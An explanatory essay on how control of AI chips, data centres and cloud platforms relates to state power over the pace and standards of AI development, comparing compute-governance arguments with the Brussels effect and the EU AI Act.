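# Computing infrastructure and state power over AI: who sets the pace and the standards

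## What AI infrastructure is, and what controlling pace and standards would mean

AI infrastructure is what companies use to build and run AI systems: specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the electricity that powers them and the software that allocates them among users. A few companies design the chips, one manufacturer makes nearly all of the advanced ones, and a handful of very large technology firms own most of the stock, which is mostly in the United States. In October 2022 the US government barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Officials, companies and scholars have since disputed how much power this infrastructure gives those who control it, and in particular whether they can set the pace of AI development and the standards that everyone else follows. The different sides often mean different things by "pace", "standards" and "control".

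### Chips, data centres and clouds

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. An ordinary processor can do the same calculations, but far too slowly to train a large model. Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would take about 400,000 years on a 2024 iPad Pro, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, originally designed for graphics), Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend.

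These chips are expensive and become outdated quickly. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. That was six times the price of Nvidia's leading chip of 2016, but the H100 did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Each generation improves so much on the last that developers soon stop training top-tier models on old chips, typically 3.9 years after a leading chip's release. A country or company that wants to keep training such models therefore needs a continuing supply of new chips.

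A data centre powers and cools the chips and links them so that thousands can work on one task. One of Nvidia's standard cabinets holds 72 GPUs, is a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a cabinet in a conventional data centre. Air cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. Electricity largely determines where such buildings go. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating capacity and about 90% of Britain's.

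Distance from the user matters much less. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel the 10,000 kilometres from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes roughly ten seconds to write a thousand words. So people can use AI all day in a country that has none of the machines that run it.

A cloud platform is a service that rents out a data centre's machines over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest. Customers abroad can rent computing power without importing chips, which is called remote access. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, own very little of the hardware they use. The hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle) own most of it, and they divide their chips among outside customers, their own AI laboratories and products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI cannot say which of these uses is the largest, so the total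 number of chips a hyperscaler owns is a poor guide to how many are used for advanced models.

### Where a model's computing power goes

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. They can count it in arithmetic operations or in chips.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into pre-training, in which the model acquires broad knowledge from text, images and other data, and post-training, which refines the model for particular uses. Inference is running the finished model each time someone sends it a request.

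*EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a small model of that name, gives the amounts stage by stage. The whole of training took about 250,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, at a cost of roughly €500,000. Pre-training accounted for some 235,000 of those hours and post-training for only about 4,000. Most of the remainder went on teaching the model to handle longer texts. To turn hours into operations, one multiplies the average speed of a chip by the running time:

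65.5 trillion operations per second × 235,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 5.5 × 10²² operations.

That average speed was 21% of the chips' theoretical maximum, and in post-training the figure fell below 10%. A count of chips therefore shows the most computing a developer could do, which may be far more than it actually does. xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, roughly nine thousand times as many as EngGPT2's pre-training used.

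Even a run of that size is a small part of a large developer's compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, and unreleased models. Final runs accounted for 12% of this spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. A developer trying to catch up may be able to skip many experiments if it already knows which ones worked.

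Running a model for users also takes computing power. A single answer needs very little, but the total is large. The Decoder reported that in one 24-hour period in early 2025, the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek read 608 billion tokens (fragments of words) and wrote 168 billion. This took an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 43,500 GPU-hours a day. At that rate, serving DeepSeek's users took as many GPU-hours in under six days as the entire training of EngGPT2, and DeepSeek's chips were about three times as fast as those used to train EngGPT2. At night, when demand fell, DeepSeek moved machines over to research and training. Because the same hardware does both jobs, a chip shortage affects both a developer's research and its service to customers.

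The two uses are now similar in size for the leading American developers. In 2025, OpenAI's split was roughly half research and training and half inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent somewhat more on development, at $4.1 billion against $2.7 billion for inference, according to figures that Epoch AI drew from press reports. Newer "reasoning" models also need more compute for inference because they work through many intermediate steps before answering.

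Developers use many kinds of chip, so their computing power is usually compared in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the computing power of a mixed stock. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used by the world's largest AI developers* (2026) converts chips to this unit by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so one million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

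H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, but inference also depends on how fast a chip can reach its memory and exchange data with its neighbours. An index from November 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, takes these into account. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are good enough for comparing large stocks of chips, but small differences in the totals mean little.

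### Frontier models and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Which model leads can depend on the task. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score overall and in mathematics, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering.

"Open-weight" describes how a developer releases a model, not how capable the model is. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents, and users send their requests there, so the developer can monitor use, refuse service or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without further contact with the developer, who cannot recall it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can remove safeguards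 more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one.

Publishing a model's weights frees users from its maker's data centres. For example, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how fast DeepSeek's open-weight V4 model ran on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei when researchers outside the company tested it. But a model with 1.6 trillion parameters needs servers full of accelerators, so users still need access to a data centre.

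### Pace and standards

"Pace" means both how fast the best AI models improve and how far behind the followers are. Researchers usually express the second in months, as the time since the best models were at a follower's current level. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026. The gap depends on the skills tested, and in October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for those relevant to cyberattack and defence.

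The speed of the frontier and the distance between it and followers can change independently. A government that denies chips to a rival may put that rival further behind without speeding up its own developers, and a pause at the frontier would let followers narrow the gap. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can bring followers closer at low cost, but it cannot push the frontier forward because it needs a stronger model to copy from. Evidence that a state controls how far behind its rivals are therefore doesn't show that it controls how fast the frontier moves.

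The term "standards" is even looser. Some standards are technical specifications for how products should work together or be tested, which experts agree on in a formal body such as the International Organization for Standardization. Others become standard because enough people use them. A small example is the H100-equivalent, a unit based on one company's product that researchers use to count the world's AI chips. Legal rules are a third category, which public authorities impose and back with penalties for companies that break them.

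A single measure can combine several of these. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a legal rule by requiring American developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also called for technical standardisation by telling a federal standards agency to develop ways of evaluating such models (Sastry, Heim et al., *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Technical standards can be harder to end so abruptly, because engineers may go on using a test or a file format for years after its author has lost interest.

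### Four kinds of control

Suppose an American cloud company owns and runs a data centre in Norway, fills it with Nvidia chips from a factory in Taiwan, and rents it to a French developer. Several parties can claim some control over the machines.

Because the American company owns the chips, it decides who may rent them and at what price, and it can cut a customer off. Private companies hold most of this kind of control. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

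Norway hosts the site. It grants the permits and the grid connection, and its police can enter the site. Hosting is about as concentrated as ownership, since 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Control over the supply of chips lies elsewhere. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory inside them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, meaning that it has so few suppliers that a government with authority over them can cut other countries off. Governments do this through export controls, laws that require a licence to send certain goods to certain countries. These controls affect future deliveries. The chips already in Norway would keep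 running, although spare parts and replacements might not arrive.

Finally, the United States has legal authority over the owner. International law lets a state claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. The US CLOUD Act requires American providers to hand over data they control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work, as Tech Policy Press notes. States can use this kind of authority over machines that are already installed, where export controls do not work well.

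Its practical reach is less certain. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, found that American operators were behind nearly half of the investment in a sample of 775 data centre projects outside the United States. They also warn that a claim of jurisdiction is weaker than control. Whether Washington could make the company in Norway shut out its French customer would depend on Washington's means of enforcement, the company's willingness to comply and agreements between the governments. The French developer can use the machines but has none of the four kinds of control. Having the building does not by itself give Norway full compute sovereignty, the ability to use AI computing power without another state's permission.

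### Four views of who decides

The infrastructure view is that whoever controls the chips and data centres decides how fast AI develops and whose standards it follows, because hardware is far easier to detect, count and withhold than data or algorithms, as Sastry and colleagues argue. On the law-and-norms view, a state can shape AI without owning the machines, since companies that want its customers must obey its laws and may find it cheaper to follow one strict set of rules everywhere. This is called the Brussels effect when the rules are the EU's. A third view is that power lies with the companies that build and run the infrastructure, some of which are challenging or even overtaking the state, according to Vili Lehdonvirta of the Oxford Internet Institute. The last view is that a lead in computing power lasts only a short time, because chips age, methods spread and followers can reproduce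 a result for much less than it first cost.

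## The case that whoever controls computing power controls AI

The idea behind the infrastructure view predates AI chips. In *States and Markets* (1988), the political economist Susan Strange distinguished two kinds of power in the world economy. Relational power is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, as when Germany got neutral Sweden to let German troops cross its territory in 1940. Structural power is the ability to shape the conditions under which everyone else has to act. Maria Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure* quotes Strange's description of it as "the power to decide how things shall be done".

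Those who hold structural power rarely need to threaten anyone, because they can change which choices are attractive. In her chapter on power, published in Spanish as *El poder en la economía mundial* (2025), Strange used the oil industry as an example. In the 1950s and 1960s, the governments of oil-producing countries were free to expel the foreign oil companies, but most could not afford to because the royalties were so much larger than any other income they could get. They could partly challenge the companies only after they had learned the oil business and used the royalties to build their own finances.

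Countries without advanced chips are in a similar position today. A government that wants its own frontier model could in principle build a chip industry first, but in practice it accepts the suppliers' terms or does without. The oil case also suggests that such power weakens when customers acquire the knowledge and money to do the work themselves.

Strange traced structural power to control over security, production, credit and knowledge, and held that none of these always outranks the rest. Computing power belongs mainly to production, though data centres also need a great deal of credit, and chip design needs knowledge that its owners can withhold. Her theory therefore supports only a modest form of the infrastructure view, in which compute strengthens a state that is already strong in other ways. Gwynn notes that critics such as Robert Keohane faulted Strange for ignoring international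 regimes, the agreed rules and institutions through which states cooperate. The same objection applies to anyone who equates power over AI with owning the machines.

### Chokepoints and panopticons

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how a state can turn a structural advantage against a particular target. The process starts with companies looking for efficiency. As a network grows, newcomers tend to connect to well-connected members, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Leaving is then hard because an alternative is of little use until many others switch too.

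SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions, grew in this way. A small group of European and American banks opened it in 1973 to replace telegrams and telex. They wanted faster payments and did not intend to create an instrument of foreign policy. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

A government with authority over a hub can use it to cut off an opponent or penalise those who deal with that opponent. Farrell and Newman call this the chokepoint effect. The government can also collect information about everyone whose business passes through the hub. This is the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building where a few people could watch everyone else.

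A state with a hub can achieve either effect only if it has legal or physical authority over the hub, and laws and agencies at home that allow it to use that authority. In finance the United States had both, as long as its European allies cooperated. On the internet it could require American companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off.

For AI chips, the chokepoint effect is stronger than the panopticon effect. A government with authority over an indispensable stage of production can refuse to supply a rival, as the United States did to China in 2022. The panopticon effect is weak because a manufacturer knows who bought a chip but does not automatically know what it is computing. Sastry and colleagues discuss ways to change this, such as an international register of AI chips. A more speculative option is a chip with a digital licence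 that a regulator renews remotely, and without which the chip slows down or stops. The regulator could then control chips already installed abroad as well as future deliveries. But when they wrote in 2024, nobody had shown that this would work, and they warn that attackers could use the same mechanism to disable computing infrastructure.

Both effects are strong in the cloud. The provider can observe how customers use its machines for as long as they rent them, and it can end the service at once. Cloud platforms also resemble Farrell and Newman's hubs more closely than chip factories do, since their customers share a network. Customers depend on a chip factory mainly because nobody else can make the product. In 2019, Farrell and Newman had only anecdotal evidence that supply chains work the same way as financial messaging.

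Using a hub as a weapon also gives others a reason to avoid it. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications infrastructure of international trade and planned to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany responded to Britain's hold over undersea cables by trying to develop wireless.

### Why hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms

AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, so those who make this case have to explain why controlling hardware matters more than controlling the other inputs. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties that make it unusually easy to govern.

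Large amounts of computing power are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and its builders need permits, a grid connection and a building that satellites can photograph. An algorithm leaves no such traces. But owners could pay to put a data centre underground, and a photograph of the roof does not show whether the machines inside are training a model or running a company's payroll.

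Compute is also excludable, meaning its holder can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the hardware. A chip running one user's job cannot run another's at the same time. By contrast, anyone can copy a published data set or algorithm at almost no cost, and the copies survive if the author deletes the original. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

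The third property is that compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and networking capacity. Nobody can measure a research team's talent this way, and proxies such as citation counts favour older researchers.

Finally, the supply chain is concentrated and slow to expand. The machines that print the finest circuits took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access to them cannot quickly build a substitute.

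Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the trained model that results, on all four properties. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

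Few organisations can produce a frontier model, but a finished model is hard to detect and easy to copy. A government that relies on compute to control AI therefore has more influence before and during training than after someone has published or stolen the weights.

These ratings show that compute is a good place to apply rules, but not that whoever applies the rules controls AI, and Sastry and colleagues do not claim that. They acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, which uses far more computation than some other AI methods, favours the conclusion that compute is important. They also expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power that any given capability needs, so that a growing range of AI could run on hardware too ordinary to regulate.

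### Cloud providers as record-keepers and enforcers

A government can rely on the companies that provide computing power to monitor how it is used. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that these companies protect AI models from theft, record who uses how much compute, verify what customers report, and deny service to those who break the rules. Airlines already keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding on the state's behalf, and banks do similar work against money laundering.

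Suppose a law requires developers to report any training run above a certain size. A cloud provider knows who is paying, and can estimate the number of operations from how many chips the customer is using and for how long. It can probably also tell a large training run from inference by the pattern of hardware use. If a run passes the threshold and the developer hasn't reported it, the provider can alert the regulator and, if the law requires it, stop the job.

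Most of this relies on information that providers already collect for billing and maintenance. But without access to a customer's code and data, providers cannot tell what data the customer is training on or whether it has run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Until then, a provider can enforce a rule about the size of a training run much more easily than a rule about how the model should behave.

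The scheme has two further difficulties. The first is that some of the largest developers own their data centres or work closely with the company that does. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use, which closes a loophole but leaves the company reporting on itself. The second is that if only one country imposes the duties, developers may move their work to countries with less oversight, and the first country would no longer be able to see the work or stop it.

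The American experience also supports Farrell and Newman's point about domestic institutions. Executive Order 14110 required providers to identify their foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. When the order was revoked, the United States lost one of its legal tools for using its central position in cloud computing, though it kept the position itself.

### Compute North and Compute South

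Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that if rules take effect at data centres, the location of those centres should help to decide whose rules apply. A state can enforce its laws most easily on its own territory, so it can impose conditions on a model that arrives at a local data centre for training. They add that this could help states that have neither the United States' leading developers nor the EU's market, which developers cannot ignore.

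To find out which states are in this position, they listed the cloud regions of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres near a city. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered Nvidia GPUs, and 49 of those regions were in China or the United States.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues then sorted countries by the chips these providers offered there. The United States, China and 15 others had A100s or H100s, the chips best suited to training at the time. The researchers call this group the Compute North. These countries could require an audit of a model's algorithms and data before training begins, and so influence which systems reach the world market. Another 13 countries, the Compute South, had only the older V100, which is good enough for running finished models. Those countries can decide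 which systems may run on local machines but have little say in how developers build them. The remaining countries, the Compute Desert, had no GPUs from these providers.

The census counted regions rather than chips, so a site with a few GPUs weighed as much as one with thousands. It left out Google's own TPUs and the private clusters of companies such as Meta. It ignored the provider's nationality, and therefore the legal authority of the provider's home state. Membership of the Compute North is also temporary, because chips such as the A100, which dates from 2020, soon become too old for training top-tier models. In the census, only the United States and the Netherlands had the newer H100s.

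A more serious problem is that developers could usually send training work to the United States without a significant loss of performance, according to experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed for the same study. A smaller country that demanded an audit might therefore lose the training runs instead of shaping the models. On this evidence, hosting gives a country real influence over developers only if they cannot easily avoid it, which in 2023 was true mainly of the United States. Inference is harder to move when users need a very quick response, as with voice assistants, so a country's power to decide what runs locally may be more secure.

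### The argument, step by step

These works do not make one single argument, but together they supply the steps for one. The claim about pace runs as follows.

1. The computing power that frontier AI requires is scarce, and a few countries and companies control it. (Needs evidence.)
2. Progress in AI depends on computing power, and developers who lack it cannot make up for it in other ways. (Needs evidence.)
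3. Some states can command the companies that make, own and rent out computing power. (Needs evidence.)
4. The advantage reinforces itself: companies with more computing power can serve more customers, whose fees and data help them build better models and buy more chips.
5. Those states can therefore hold followers back by denying them computing power, and can slow the frontier by limiting the total supply.

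The claim about standards uses some of the same material but needs an additional step.

1. Developers need large data centres to train frontier models and to offer them to many users.
2. States that can command the owners of those data centres can attach conditions to their use, such as a licence or a safety test.
3. Developers who have built their products and stored their data on one cloud platform find it costly to leave.
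4. Control of access turns into control of standards, because developers apply the conditions to all their work and other countries adopt them. (Needs evidence.)
5. Those states therefore decide whose standards AI follows.

Sastry and colleagues argue that AI progress depends on computing power, citing what developers have spent on it. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, while the computation available per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more, and performance improved predictably as they did. This is good evidence that compute helps, but much weaker evidence that a developer with less of it must fall behind, since a follower can copy methods that the leader paid to discover.

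Supporters of the infrastructure view have partly conceded this. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year despite export controls. It compares computing power to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many products or supply a large market. On this view, America's advantage lies in running AI throughout its economy, trying more approaches at once and selling services abroad. This is a plausible account of economic power, but it supports only part of the claim about pace, because a country could use far more AI than its rivals without having better models.

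Slowing frontier AI requires different controls from holding back a rival. Sastry and colleagues describe two methods. Governments could cap annual production of AI chips, or they could buy most of the leading chips and release them in stages, with a review every six months or so. Either method would affect only new chips, and researchers would keep improving algorithms. A government that acted alone would also restrain its own companies while foreign competitors carried on. Sastry and colleagues thought in 2024 that governments would find it increasingly difficult to speed AI up with their own funding, because private investment was becoming so large.

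How long the power would last depends partly on whether the advantage reinforces itself, though neither conclusion requires that it does. Farrell and Newman describe this pattern at Google and Facebook, where users attract more users and generate data that improve the business. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found signs of it in cloud computing, with providers putting their best chips where the first large developers were and later developers sending their work there. But they could not rule out the simpler explanation that new chips reach the United States first and spread later, in which case the advantage would shrink over time.

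Whether states can command the owners of computing infrastructure depends partly on who holds the power. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which "an actor" can use its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The actor need not be a state. If a cloud company can refuse its own government, the concentration of computing power gives power to the company rather than the country. A bargaining advantage is also less than control, because the other side can refuse the terms and accept the consequences.

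The step from controlling access to setting standards has the least support. Sastry and colleagues report that Google and OpenAI, as early investors in large training runs, played a significant part in shaping the first norms of language-model research. This suggests that computing power can bring influence over how others work, but here companies held that influence, and they gained it by being first rather than by denying anyone access. SWIFT is a closer parallel, because banks that joined the network adopted its common message standards. But the banks wrote those standards through their own cooperative, and governments later used SWIFT to monitor and exclude others without needing to write the standards themselves.

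## The case that laws and norms have their own sources of power

The main theory behind the law-and-norms view is the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules through companies that find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. EU rules can then shape sales in countries that never adopted them. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford argued that the EU was the only jurisdiction that could do this on its own across many fields of law, from antitrust and privacy to health and the environment.

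Bradford calls it the de facto Brussels effect when companies extend the rules themselves, and the de jure Brussels effect when other governments copy the EU's law. Either can happen without the other, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, produced both. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a count in which 58% of popular websites offered American users the GDPR rights to have their data deleted and to take it to another service. By then six countries, including Japan and Argentina, had adopted similar rules.

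EU politicians hoped to repeat this with the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring and in medical devices, to manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT.

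### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, set out five conditions for the de facto effect, all of which must hold.

A large market is the most obvious source of power, but its size matters only in relation to what a company can sell elsewhere. An EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals barely affected American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese makers sold many there and adapted. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, using 2021 figures. The European Commission, the EU's executive, expected only 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to count as high-risk, so the market subject to the strictest duties is much smaller.

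A government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning officials who understand the product and can punish or exclude those who break the rules. For most breaches, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's annual turnover. The EU's expertise is less certain, since the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible for any large data set. Regulators also do not always use their powers. Several large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and in 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that 98% of the major GDPR cases referred there remained unresolved.

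The rules must also be stricter than those elsewhere, because a company that meets the strictest rule will often satisfy the laxer ones too. Until the 1980s, the United States had the stricter consumer and environmental rules. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, find the AI Act strict on banned uses, high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. It places few requirements on other systems, some of which face tougher rules elsewhere. China, for example, had regulated recommendation algorithms by 2022.

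Strict rules achieve little if their targets can escape by moving. Bradford therefore distinguishes elastic targets, such as capital, from inelastic ones, such as consumers. A bank can move its trading out of Frankfurt, but the EU's 450 million people will not emigrate to use a different AI product. The AI Act applies wherever a system's output is used in the EU, so a developer cannot avoid it by keeping its servers in Texas. Providers have more room to avoid obligations within the Act because, as Almada and Radu point out, they can, within limits, declare that their own systems are not high-risk. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have less freedom, because extra duties apply once training exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

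The last condition is non-divisibility, meaning that the company must find it impossible, or not worth the money, to treat its markets separately. Sometimes the reason is legal. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so when the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal collapsed worldwide even though American authorities had cleared it. Sometimes the reason is technical, as when Google had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe. Often it is economic. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemical rules, since running one process costs less than two. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford adds that some companies do not want to tell their other customers that they protect Europeans better.

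The cost of making separate versions of an AI product for different markets depends on how early in development the versions have to separate. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early separation "early forking". If a rule changes what data a company may train on, the company may have to train a second model. If the rule only requires an on-screen notice, the company can show it only to Europeans. Similarly, when European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla limited Autopilot in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

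### Stay, extend or leave: a worked example

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, both in the EU and elsewhere, and the EU introduces a strict rule for such software. The company has to decide whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to apply the rule worldwide. Four amounts matter:

- P is its yearly profit in the EU before the rule.
- C is the cost of complying in the EU.
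- W is the extra cost of applying the rule everywhere else, including sales lost to cheaper competitors.
- S is the extra cost of keeping a second, non-compliant version for other markets.

The company applies the rule worldwide if W is less than S. It stays in the EU if P is greater than C plus the smaller of W and S. The figures below are invented and are in millions of euros a year.

| | P | C | W | S | What the company does |
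|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 30 | 25 | 40 | Stays and sells one version worldwide |
| A second version becomes cheap | 100 | 30 | 25 | 10 | Stays and splits its product |
| The EU market is small | 20 | 30 | 25 | 40 | Leaves the EU |

In the starting case, the company is €45 million a year better off staying in the EU than leaving (100 − 30 − 25), and customers outside the EU also get the EU version. This is the de facto Brussels effect. If a second version costs only €10 million, the company obeys the rule in the EU but sells the old product elsewhere, so the EU protects its own residents without setting a global standard. If profit in the EU is only €20 million, the company leaves because compliance would cost €30 million.

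Simply comparing profit in the EU with the cost of complying there gives the wrong answer in close cases. If the profit were €50 million and the other starting figures were unchanged, the company could pay the €30 million to comply but not a further €25 million for the worldwide change, so it would leave. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore note that companies actually make the two decisions at the same time.

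Real estimates exist mainly for C. The Commission estimated the cost of the draft Act at 6 to 10% of investment in a high-risk system, while a study it had commissioned put it at up to 17%. Whether the rule spreads depends on W and S, which vary by product. None of the four amounts depends directly on who owns the data centre, so a state with little computing power can hope to use its market in this way.

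### How one country's law becomes another's

Bradford expects the de jure effect to follow from the de facto one, because exporters that already comply with EU rules lobby their own governments to adopt them so that competitors at home bear the same costs. The evidence for this is thin. Siegmann and Anderljung report that researchers have demonstrated it for only one EU measure, an environmental management scheme.

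Governments more often copy EU laws because it is convenient. The laws are detailed and available in many languages, and Bradford suggests that a government with few specialists can in effect leave the drafting to a better-staffed agency. The EU also promotes its rules in international bodies and can write them into trade agreements. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that the AI Act would appeal most to smaller states that trade heavily with the EU and have no large AI companies to object. They thought the US federal government was much less likely to copy it.

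A copied law may also change very little. More than a dozen countries adopted rules modelled on the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, although that directive had produced few significant court cases in the EU. Counting the countries with similar laws can therefore exaggerate the EU's influence over what companies do.

### Coalitions, private standards and norms

Other theories also identify sources of power outside infrastructure, without relying on the EU's particular habits. Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that the governments with the largest internal markets write the rules of the world economy. Rules converge when these great powers agree, but when they disagree, each recruits allies for its own standard, and rival standards can persist. Bradford replies that where the five conditions hold, the stricter rule prevails even if the great powers disagree.

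Whether one jurisdiction's AI standards spread to others depends largely on divisibility. If developers can cheaply make one version for Europe and another for the United States, both standards can last. Siegmann and Anderljung doubt that strict Chinese rules would spread through global companies, because many of them already sell a separate product in China. Bradford observes that China has instead exported standards by building infrastructure abroad, which fits the infrastructure view better than the Brussels effect.

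Market size counts for less in the private bodies that write technical standards. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that influence there goes to participants who have technical expertise, learn early what is on the agenda and arrive with a common position. Companies can coordinate more easily in Europe, where national standards bodies feed into regional ones, than in the United States, where standards organisations are more fragmented and often compete. On this theory, a country could have more computing power than any other and still lack influence because it learned too late what was on the agenda. But companies that run very large AI systems also learn things that others cannot, so expertise depends partly on infrastructure.

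States with neither a large market nor much expertise can still try to change what others regard as acceptable. Political scientists call people and governments that do this "norm entrepreneurs". Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe the process in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). Campaigners first persuade a few states. Once roughly a third of all states have joined, the rest come under pressure to conform, because they care about their reputation and want to belong. The paper's example is the campaign against landmines, which Canada helped lead. About 60 governments supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December.

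The United States, Russia and China did not sign. That limits the lesson for AI, since a norm that the United States and China both rejected would leave out the governments with authority over most frontier developers. Even a broad statement of principles can fail to win the support of an important country. At the Paris summit of February 2025, China and all the EU's members supported a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to (Crum, 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*).

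### Doubts about the AI Act as a model

Scholars who accept Bradford's mechanism disagree about how much of the AI Act would spread abroad through it. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a strong effect for medical devices, because manufacturers tend to sell one device worldwide and would have to repeat safety studies, which account for much of the development cost, for a second version. They expected little effect on credit scoring or government systems, whose suppliers are mostly local. Bans also tend not to spread, because a company can withdraw a forbidden product from the EU and keep selling it elsewhere.

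Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a 2022 analysis from the American think tank, predicted a more limited effect and distinguished platforms from local software. LinkedIn's recommendation systems learn from a worldwide network of users, so its owner, Microsoft, would find it hard to separate a European version. A firm that builds hiring software for individual employers already makes different models for different jobs and languages, so it could follow the EU rules for its European models and skip expensive requirements, such as human oversight, elsewhere. The job-ranking company in the worked example might therefore split its product more readily than its starting figures suggest.

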